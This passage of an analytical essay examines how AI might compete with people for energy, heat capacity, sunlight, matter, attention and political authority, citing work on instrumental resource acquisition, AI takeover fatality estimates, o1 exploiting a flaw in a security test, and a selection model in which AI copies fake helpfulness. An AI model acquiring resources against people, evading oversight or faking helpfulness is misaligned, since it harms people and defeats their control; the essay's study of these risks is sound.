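Satellite failures and data links would lower all these limits. Outside estimates suggest that even mass-produced Starlink satellites cost around $1,000 per kilogram to build. At that price and 40 kilograms per kilowatt, computing in orbit would be too expensive even if launches were free, so it needs lighter and cheaper satellites as well as cheaper rockets.

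At costs between the two limits, companies would put new data centres in orbit and keep installing new chips in existing ones on the ground, so computing would expand in both places. Bardi predicted that AI would move to space and leave most of the Earth to people. That would require costs below the lower limit, or rules that restrict computing on the ground.

The effect on people also depends on what limits AI's growth. If the limit is chips, each one sent into orbit is one fewer on the ground, which leaves more land and electricity for other uses. If the limit is power and building sites, AI companies can install more chips in total by putting some in orbit. Households might then have cheaper electricity but more expensive phones, because phone makers and AI companies would be competing for chip production.

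## Sunlight, waste heat and the matter of the Earth

A self-sustaining AI would not depend on paying customers, so it could keep expanding on the ground and in orbit until it reached a physical limit. Before then, it might take the sunlight that reaches the Earth and the planet's rock and metal, and the heat from its machines might make the Earth too hot for people.

### Why an AI might keep acquiring resources

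The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a self-improving AI would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever its goal. Energy and matter help with almost any project. An AI designed to prove theorems could use them to build more computers, and one designed to make cars could use them to build more factories.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) expects agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, to share some instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. One of these shared goals is acquiring resources. People gather wealth partly for status, but Bostrom argues that even an AI with nobody to impress would have reason to go beyond a modest level, because extra resources would let it run faster, keep backup copies and build stronger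 defences. Expansion might also take very little effort, because a single space probe that could copy itself would be enough to start settling other star systems.

Bostrom's most extreme example is an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Suppose it starts with one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The tenth check then raises its confidence by less than one part in a billion, but the AI would still prefer that to doing nothing. The example works only if the AI gives up nothing it values by checking. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without the technology to expand easily, and may not be possible for one whose rivals have already taken everything.

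Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their model divides the universe into regions and adds up the value the agent places on the final state of each:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the region's term in the agent's utility function, U. Suppose an agent cares only about what it builds on the Moon. A solar farm on the Earth would take 1 unit of energy to build and later produce 5. Building the farm can't lower U if the agent can spare the first unit until the farm replaces it, and the agent will build it if the best plan for the Moon needs the net gain of 4 units. The agent's indifference to the Earth therefore doesn't protect people. In the model, an agent leaves a region alone only if it values the region as it is or gains nothing by using it,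 and it trades only when it gains more from trade than from force.

The model has one agent, which knows the result of every action and always chooses the best plan. A real AI might face rivals or people who fight back, and either could make a resource not worth taking.

### Whether an AI could have enough

Economists often assume local nonsatiation, meaning that a consumer always prefers at least a little more of something. Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, argues that this assumption would fail for an AI that could rewrite its own goals. Such an AI could change what it wanted until it had enough, which economists call reaching a bliss point. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes his suggestion that designers might deliberately give AI this ability so that it could become a "harmless stoner". He sees a similar tendency in people, who spend more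 on services and less on additional goods as they get richer.

Bostrom's earlier paper gives a reason to doubt this. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. An AI that wants to make paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it rewrote itself to be content with none, so it would have a reason not to. Omohundro also expects most systems to protect their goals from change, though both writers allow exceptions. One of Bostrom's exceptions is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Smith's idea might therefore work if designers could give an AI the final goal of being satisfied. Even then, the AI might want resources to stop anyone from interrupting its satisfaction.

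The comparison with people only partly supports Smith. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since the 1970s, but it is still far higher than in poor countries. An AI's demand for resources could likewise level off at far more than people could spare.

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that some wants have a limit. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody hoards oxygen on land. They argue, however, that an AI with many goals would stop expanding only if all of them had limits. A single open-ended goal would keep it expanding, as would a goal it could never be certain of having achieved.

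This argument is stronger the more goals an AI has. If it had 20 independent goals, each with a 95 percent chance of having a limit, the chance that all 20 had limits would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. But nobody knows how many goals a future AI would have, and the same training would shape all of them, so they would probably not be independent.

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that companies would not settle for an easygoing AI, because one that works harder earns more. He pointed to a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence in one task, but not of a wish for resources beyond it. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, he and Soares add that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a harder-working one to do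 its job.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide, so that they don't have to act against their developers to get it. This would help most if these easily met wants were the main source of conflict. An AI that also wanted to disempower its developers could accept what they gave it and concentrate on disempowering them.

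### How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The planet's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so 1 watt per square metre amounts to 510 terawatts. People use about 20 terawatts today:

20 ÷ 510 = 0.04 watts per square metre

The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps roughly 2 watts per square metre, about 50 times as much heat as people's energy use releases today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) likewise treats today's waste heat as negligible compared with carbon emissions. But the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned decades ago that waste heat could become important if energy use kept growing.

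The law used earlier for radiators in orbit also gives the temperature of a planet. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, the Earth absorbs about 70 percent of it, and the planet's surface is four times as large as the disc that faces the Sun:

1,361 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 238 watts per square metre

To radiate that much, a surface must have a temperature of

(238 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ = 255 kelvins

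This is the Earth's radiating temperature, −18 °C. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat. If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the new radiating temperature would be

255 × 2^¼ = 303 kelvins

| Heat released, in terawatts | Watts per square metre | Rise in radiating temperature |
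|---|---|---|
| 20 (today) | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 510 | 1 | 0.3 °C |
| 5,100 | 10 | 2.6 °C |
| 51,000 | 100 | 23 °C |
| 121,000 (all absorbed sunlight) | 238 | 48 °C |

These figures understate the warming at ground level, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Such feedbacks might triple the smaller increases, so 5,100 terawatts could warm the ground by about 8 °C. The table understates the warming far more at the top of its range. According to climate models, a very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space. Adding 20,000 to 30,000 terawatts of heat might reach that limit, and beyond it the oceans would keep evaporating and the planet would keep warming.

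People would die long before the oceans were gone. Even if none of the heat escaped, 121,000 terawatts would take about 1,000 years to boil away all the seawater. A person cannot survive for long in fully humid air at about 35 °C, because sweat no longer evaporates. Machines can be designed to work in hotter surroundings. Overheating would eventually limit an AI too, because its chips would become harder to cool, but probably at a much higher temperature. In Gause's tubes, P. aurelia had a similar advantage over P. caudatum, because it tolerated waste better.

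Waste heat can harm people by changing their environment, even if they are not competing with AI for energy. Suppose an AI ran entirely on deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. People would lose no fuel that they use today, but the AI's waste heat could still make the Earth uninhabitable. To prevent this, people would need a limit on the total heat that machines released on the Earth. Reserving a share of the world's electricity for households would not help.

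How much an AI's energy use warms the Earth depends heavily on the source. Fusion, fission, fossil fuels and power beamed down from orbit all add heat that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface. Solar panels use light that would have arrived anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than the ground. This extra heat can be substantial in a bright desert. If the sand reflects 35 percent of the light and the panels reflect 10 percent, the panels absorb an extra quarter of the sunlight, slightly more than the fifth they turn into electricity. A solar-powered AI would still probably run short of land before it overheated the planet, since 100 terawatts would need about a fifth of the world's farmland or an equal area of desert, whereas an AI with fusion power would not face this limit.

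How soon heat could become a problem depends on how fast energy use grows. If data centres grew by 14 percent a year from their 55 gigawatts in 2025, they would reach 510 terawatts after about 70 years. Robots could shorten that time. *The industrial explosion* describes robots building more robots and factories, so that physical production speeds up along with AI. If the world's energy use doubled every year, it would pass 510 terawatts within five years and 121,000 within 13. No industry has grown that fast at such a scale, and metal shortages could slow such growth. An AI could also do much of its computing in space, where the heat would not warm the Earth.

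### The Earth's share of the Sun

People and AI could compete for sunlight on a far larger scale if an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors. This structure would be a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if it consisted of many separate satellites. Some people argue that the solar system has so much energy that even a very powerful AI would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay to rebut this argument.

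The Earth intercepts only a tiny part of the Sun's light. Its share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit:

(6.37 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this share with the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about $170 billion at the time. That fraction comes to $77, yet Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI would likewise need some reason to leave the sunlight to people, even if the loss were trivial to it. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could earn the sunlight through trade, because their work might be worth less to the AI than the light.

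Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily, but he thinks nobody knows how to make an AI want that. Human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Even if 99 percent of the energy were lost in making food, an AI would have to give up only 80 terawatts, or two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output.

Leaving sunlight for the Earth would also take some effort. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap in them would not stay lined up with the planet, and that infrared from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The effect on temperature is hard to predict, because the collectors would have to give off about as much energy as they absorbed, so the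 total power reaching the Earth might hardly change. But even if the temperature stayed comfortable, a complete swarm would kill crops by blocking the visible light they need for photosynthesis.

Soares emphasises that an AI could use both the Sun and the Earth. Living things would be worth little as fuel compared with the Sun, because all the world's plants, animals and microbes contain about as much chemical energy as the Earth receives in sunlight in a day and a half. The ground they occupy could be more valuable, especially while all of the AI's machines were still on the Earth.

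Rock and metal are also worth more to a builder than living things are. The Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so it is a large part of the solid material near the Sun. It is also the hardest of the four to take apart, because lifting its material away against gravity would take an average of about 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 1.5 for Mercury. An AI would therefore have a reason to begin with Mercury and the asteroids. But about a week of the Sun's full output would be enough to take apart the Earth as well, so if an AI had all of that energy, material that is easier to extract elsewhere might only delay the loss of the planet.

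### What it would cost to spare people

Although physics determines how much sunlight the Earth receives and how much a given amount of heat warms it, how much energy an AI used and whether it left any for people would depend on its goals. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of its industry. But he argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that even a very weak reason could be enough for the AI to spare them.

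He expects that sparing people would slow an AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The cost of a delay comes from the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. By a common estimate, the reachable part shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore cost

1 ÷ (5 billion × 12) = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

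of everything the AI could ever reach, well under a billionth.

The resources the AI would have to give up depend on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that even saving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in a shelter would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. An AI with slight concern for people might therefore save their lives but destroy almost everything else they value.

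These fractions are so small because the total includes resources in billions of galaxies. An AI that cared only about the solar system would lose about half the mass of the rocky planets by sparing the Earth. It could still feed everyone with a tiny part of the Sun's output, so it would give up far more to save the planet than to save only the people.

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and about half of all people would die on average. By takeover, he means AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

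| Cause, if AI takes over | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to keep power | 5% |
| An AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% |
| All causes | about 25% |

In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which gives total expected deaths of

25% + 75% × 35% = 51%

The estimate for industrial expansion rests mainly on two further guesses. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 percent that the AI has this motivation and that it is enough. He then adjusts for the possibility that the AI cares more than slightly or does not want to expand quickly.

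### Whether slight concern leads to slight spending

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that people don't normally spend a small share of their budget on something just because they slightly value it. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples $0.05, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of your fruit money on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, and still find a better use for every resource it could devote to them.

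The disagreement depends on how the AI values what it owns. Let G be the number of galaxies it can use, let H be 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't, and let c be the strength of its concern. If each additional galaxy is worth as much as the last, the value of an outcome is

V = G + c × H

The AI then spares people only if c is larger than the number of galaxies it would lose. A billionth of the reachable universe could include several galaxies, so even a cost that small would require considerable concern. If each additional galaxy is worth less than the one before, the value might instead be

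V = ln G + c × H

The AI compares c, its level of concern, with the fraction of its resources it would lose. If that fraction is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, almost any concern is enough to outweigh the loss.

Greenblatt replied that he had in mind an AI that would give up a little to respect the wishes of those who already exist, however rich it became, so his argument did not rely on diminishing returns. Most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy more useful. His critics answered that this is a human attitude, which AI training may not produce. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly regard the human wish to preserve nature as a peculiarity that an AI would be unlikely to share.

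They use chimpanzees to show how concern can fall short. Many people care about chimpanzees and pay to protect them, but chimpanzees are still endangered because people also want their land and timber. The comparison is inexact because preserving a forest can cost the people who live near it far more than a billionth of their income. But it shows that concern spread over many people can fail to protect animals when others have a use for their habitat. Greenblatt himself says that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, and accepts that an AI might have the same failing.

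Part of his optimism depends on trade with distant agents. An AI might meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping people alive, or it might cooperate with agents that it could never contact but whose choices it could predict. In a later comment he estimated only about a 35 percent chance that AI would care enough about people on its own account to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on them. He thought trade would give the AI enough incentive in about 75 percent of cases, if the AI took it into account and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One critic replied that outsiders might prefer to keep people in storage or in a kind of zoo. There is no evidence that such trading partners exist, so the 35 percent figure is a safer guide to what people could count on. Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most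 people from about 25 to 35 percent.

### Impatience and competition between AIs

Greenblatt's billionth applies only to an AI willing to wait. Suppose it valued resources 5 percent less for each year of delay, as a human investor might. Waiting a month would then reduce the value of its plans by about 0.4 percent, more than 200 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Slight concern for people would not be enough to make it accept that loss. But an impatient AI might be less dangerous in another way, because a takeover that took years would be worth less to it, and it might accept a deal that gave it something sooner.

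Competition could also force AIs to hurry, even if each would have waited had it faced no rivals. If their industries doubled every year, a one-month pause would leave an AI about 6 percent smaller than a rival that had started at the same size and kept building. The rival might use that advantage to seize more territory or win a war. If sparing people slowed an AI's growth permanently, the gap would keep widening, as it did between the two depositors in Hardin's bank. An AI that cared about people might then lose its resources to one that did not.

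The AIs could avoid this by agreeing on a limit and checking that everyone kept to it. Such an agreement would be especially important for heat, because each AI would keep all the output of its own machines while the warming affected the whole planet. If one of ten equal AIs stopped releasing heat on the Earth to protect people, the total would fall by only a tenth, and the others could soon add that much back by growing.

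## Human attention and support as resources AI systems draw on

Human attention, unlike sunlight and metal, would not exist without people. AI companies need it from the customers who use their products and from the engineers who check what AI systems produce. People need it from one another, above all as children. An AI that depends on human attention therefore depends on living people, which would not be true of an AI that needed only land and electricity.

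Reading and listening use up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," as the American economist Herbert Simon wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015), he compared this to the way lettuce runs short as a neighbour's pet rabbits multiply. Simon also observed that the burden of information falls more on the recipient, according to Hapgood's *designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018). AI makes this imbalance worse, because a program can write in seconds a page that takes a person minutes to read.

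Eight billion people who are each awake for 16 hours a day have a total of 128 billion waking hours a day. Nobody can manufacture more of these hours or save unused ones for later. More attention would let more AI products find customers and more human musicians find listeners, so by Gause's test attention limits both. For some tasks, AI systems can substitute for human attention by doing part of the checking.

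### Reviewing what AI writes

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, and a colleague reads each one before it is added. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

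By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
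| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, the number of unreviewed changes grew faster than these shares suggest. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment from a person also rose, from 39 to about 65, mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

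There was no obvious fall in quality. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, and developers did not seem to make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. These coarse measures miss security flaws and hard-to-maintain code. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what other companies could expect.

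The need for human attention slowed the company down. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer. The company kept up by sending more work to AI reviewers, which use computing power instead of people's time. Simon argued that a computer saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. AI reviewers may not always meet that test, since automated reviewers wrote about half of the comments on pull requests.

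Programmers disagree about whether people should review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want a person accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest, forbidding human review of code in its instructions to its AI agents.

### Chatbots, friends and family

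AI products compete most directly with one another. Two chatbots that answer the same questions have a niche overlap close to 1, and a customer who is happy with one has little reason to spend time with the other.

It is harder to establish how much time chatbots take from other people, because most published figures are for users and messages, not hours. Economists at OpenAI and Harvard counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or fewer than four messages per user per day. If writing a message and reading the reply takes a minute, the average user spent under four minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average American spends about 35 minutes a day socialising and 2.6 hours watching television. Only about 2 percent of the messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Use has grown since then, and some people talk to a chatbot for hours, which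 the average doesn't show.

Companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner, are more likely to take time from human friends. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. But 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and only 6 percent spent less.

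*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed nearly 1,000 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The effects were small. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

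In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for three weeks while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives, although those who thought of it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships. Having a comparison group makes this a better test of whether companions displace friends, but the study involved fewer than 200 people and only ten minutes of chatting a day, so it cannot rule out harm to people who spend their evenings with a companion for years.

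A company that sells companionship needs its customers' time, but it does not need them to be well. It may even earn more from lonely customers, as a casino earns more from people who cannot stop gambling.

### AI output and human authors

AI already produces a large share of new music, but people listen to little of it. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that the French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and 75,000 a day, or 44 percent of all uploads, in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports nearly 90,000 a day by June, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At three minutes a track, someone listening 16 hours a day would need 281 days to hear one day's AI uploads.

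AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that were still the case, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer. In one American case, a man used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $8 million in royalties. Streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, so this fraud costs human musicians money without taking any listeners from them.

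AI music's low share of streams doesn't show that people prefer human music. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of participants could not tell the two apart. In a survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but Deezer's data indicated that 57 percent of people had some in theirs (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer has so far kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, and it has announced a switch that removes them from searches as well (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). In effect, the service reserves most of its listeners' attention for human musicians. If other services recommended AI music freely, human musicians could lose far more attention.

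AI-written text is also common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The share with text that AI had written or edited rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, to about 24 percent. It was 30.2 percent for long pages, 16.7 percent for medium ones and 15.2 percent for short ones. Nearly four fifths of the increase came from the lowest-ranked groups of sites, which probably have few readers. As with music, AI's share of what is published is a poor guide to its share of what people read.

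### A model in which AI depends on people's help

People also support AI by repairing it. After a failure, somebody has to notice the problem, decide which systems to bring back, and pay for the work. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a theoretical model, without measurements of real AI populations, to examine whether this dependence would lead AI to benefit people.

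The model follows AI lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share the same training, such as one company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and takes three months to a year. Lineages that leave more copies in the next generation become more common, even if no AI plans for this.

In each cycle, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into making more copies. Helping uses a fraction c of those resources. With probability p, a shared failure hits every copy at once, and copies then continue only if people restore them. People restore a copy that has helped them with probability s and one that has not with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, people restore all the copies that helped them and no others, and if s is 0.5, they choose at random.

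Let h_H be the number of copies each act of human restoration brings back, h_A the number the lineage restores by itself for each copy, and m the number of new copies in a normal cycle. On average, each copy then leaves

| | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that helps people | s × h_H + h_A | m × (1 − c) |
| A copy that does not | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Helping people works like insurance. It slows a lineage down in normal cycles and protects it after a failure. If people direct their help perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, a lineage in which no copy helps people will disappear at the first failure, however fast it grew before. A lineage that mixes the two kinds of behaviour grows more slowly but survives. The share of helpful copies that gives the fastest growth in the long run is

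f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) / (2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (h_A/h_H) / (2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that people give to the wrong copies, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to do without people.

Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. The table gives the share of copies that would help people at different values of h_A, expressed as a percentage of h_H.

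| Accuracy of people's help (s) | No self-restoration | 10% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, selection does not favour any helping if people's accuracy is below about 86 percent, even for a lineage that cannot restore itself. It also does not favour any helping if a lineage can restore itself at least about 20 percent as well as people can restore it, even if people never make a mistake.

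People can get much better results by also rewarding helpful copies in normal cycles, for instance with more computing power. If the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. In the example, with perfect accuracy, a reward worth 10 percent of a copy's normal output would be enough.

### How the incentive to help people weakens

An AI population can outgrow people's capacity to support it. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of copies, and a lineage can restore itself 5 percent as well as people can restore it. If the AI population slightly more than quadruples, each copy's share of human help falls below a quarter of what it was, so the lineage's ability to restore itself rises above 20 percent of what people can do for it. The AIs' incentive to help people then disappears, although neither the technology nor people's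 behaviour has changed. The incentive is lost permanently if the population can keep growing without human help.

Lineages can also spend resources on restoring themselves. In the model, each unit of resources spent on helping people produces (2s − 1) × h_H / c units of protection. Once self-restoration produces more protection per unit than that, selection favours spending everything on it, and helpful behaviour drops abruptly to zero. The software company's switch to AI reviewers was a human decision, but it shows how quickly a substitute for people's work can spread once it is cheap enough.

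People may also stop directing their help carefully. Judging which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and if those who make no effort share equally in the benefits, careful judgement dies out in the model. Something similar could happen within companies, since a reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment is unlikely to be judging each as carefully as before.

Punishing unhelpful AI can favour copies that only pretend to help. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people misjudge 10 percent of copies, genuine help uses 10 percent of a copy's resources and faking it uses 15 percent. Penalties that remove between about 12 and 56 percent of an unhelpful copy's offspring favour genuine help. Heavier penalties favour faking, because genuinely helpful copies are sometimes punished by mistake, while successful fakes never are. Good behaviour can also fade once people lose control.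 If helping takes 5 percent of a copy's resources and brings no advantage, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful copies falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within 50 cycles, roughly one human generation.

### How much help people need to survive

Some help may still be too little. The model assumes that helpful copies raise the growth rate of the human population, that unhelpful ones lower it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no upper limit to AI's influence, the share of helpful copies that people need is

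harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of the two kinds of copy. If the effects are equally strong, half of all copies must help. With the failure rate and cost used above, selection never favours more than 20 percent, so the benefit would have to be more than four times the harm.

Even if the benefit were nine times the harm, people would need 10 percent of copies to help them. If the lineage cannot restore itself, that requires an accuracy of about 92 percent, compared with 86 percent for any help at all. If accuracy is perfect, it requires self-restoration below about 10 percent of human capacity, compared with 20 percent for any help at all. If the share falls short and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines to zero in the model.

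Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, all for lineages unable to restore themselves. Selection favoured some help in 7.9 percent of the combinations and enough help in 2.4 percent. A reward in normal cycles worth 20 percent of a copy's output raised the share with enough help to 36.4 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values chosen and are not probabilities of human survival.

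AI's complete dependence on people protects them in a different way. If AI cannot restore itself, and people's capacity to restore it falls to zero as their number does, then each failure destroys more of the AI population when people are scarce. AI's influence then declines, and people can recover. As long as that influence has an upper limit, AI cannot drive the human population to zero, even if too few copies help people. This protects people only against extinction. In one simulation, the human population declined until the AI population collapsed, then recovered and faced a growing AI population again.

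When AI systems can only partly restore themselves, chance can decide whether enough of them come to help people. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with people's capacity to restore AI rising and falling with the human population. In 52 percent, enough AI copies came to help people within ten human generations. In the simulation they describe where this didn't happen, AI had few early failures to hold it back, so its influence grew before helpful behaviour could spread.

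The results rest on several strong assumptions:

- Copies inherit their behaviour, and lineages spread by natural selection without planning ahead.
- Copies in a lineage choose their actions independently but all fail together. If they acted as one, a lineage would help people either always or never.
- In most of the results, the AI population adjusts at once to the behaviour that selection favours. In the simulations of adjustment, it took 12 to 45 human generations.
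- A simple formula links AI's behaviour to human population growth, without food, energy or an economy.

The first assumption fits today's AI poorly. Companies decide which models to copy and which to withdraw, and they can deliberately change a model's behaviour in the next round of training. They can also bring back a model because it is profitable, even if it benefits no one but its users. The theoretical model is more relevant to AI systems that spread with little human direction, but it leaves out planning ahead, which such systems might do.

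### What happens when AI no longer needs attention

AI products compete for people's time with one another, with human authors and, to an uncertain extent, with friends and family. AI as a whole also depends on people to be customers, make repairs and, less than before, review its work. For example, a musician can lose an audience to AI even though the companies behind it still need people to listen.

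Competition for human attention would ease if AI no longer needed it. A self-sustaining AI would have no reason to fill a streaming service with songs or keep people talking late at night, unless it wanted to persuade them, for instance before an election. But it would still need energy, land and metal, and people would have lost one of the few things they could offer in exchange. For dependence to protect people in Lo and Zhao's model, AI must need help that only people can give, which is more specific than needing attention, and people must be able to withhold that help from systems that harm them.

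Companies have little reason to preserve AI systems' dependence on people. Repairs and reviews that require a person take time, so a company that automates them can move faster than its competitors. The company gains that advantage even though any loss of human influence over AI affects everyone. Preserving the dependence would therefore probably require rules that apply to all companies, such as requiring human approval before a failed AI system restarts. Those rules would work only if the people giving approval had enough time to judge what they were approving.

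## Political authority: who decides how everything else is divided

Political authority is the recognised power to make decisions that others must follow, such as whether a data centre may open or who may pump water from a river. Two parties can divide electricity or land, but they cannot both have the final say on the same decision, however much they invest. A town and a data centre can each take half of a gigawatt, and new power stations can relieve a shortage. But if a county board has the final say on a building permit, the developer doesn't, and if state law lets the developer build anyway, the board has lost the decision entirely.

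### Ways to divide authority

Only one body can hold a given final decision, but governments can divide different decisions among different bodies, for example by jurisdiction. Each Virginia county decides how to use its own land, so a data centre developer refused in one county can apply in the next. A refusal therefore protects the county's land, but it does little to keep down households' electricity bills if the data centre opens elsewhere on the same grid.

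Authority can also be divided by subject. In the United States, a federal commission oversees wholesale electricity markets, states regulate the electricity rates most households pay, and local boards control building. A data centre may need approval from all three levels.

A veto lets one body block what another has decided, so it helps whoever gains when nothing changes. In Prince William County, a court ruling was enough to stop the Digital Gateway data-centre campus, which helped the residents who opposed it. In Maine, the legislature passed the country's first statewide pause on data centres on 14 April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Her veto helped developers. Each extra veto therefore protects residents where construction needs permission, and AI companies where a limit on AI needs a new law.

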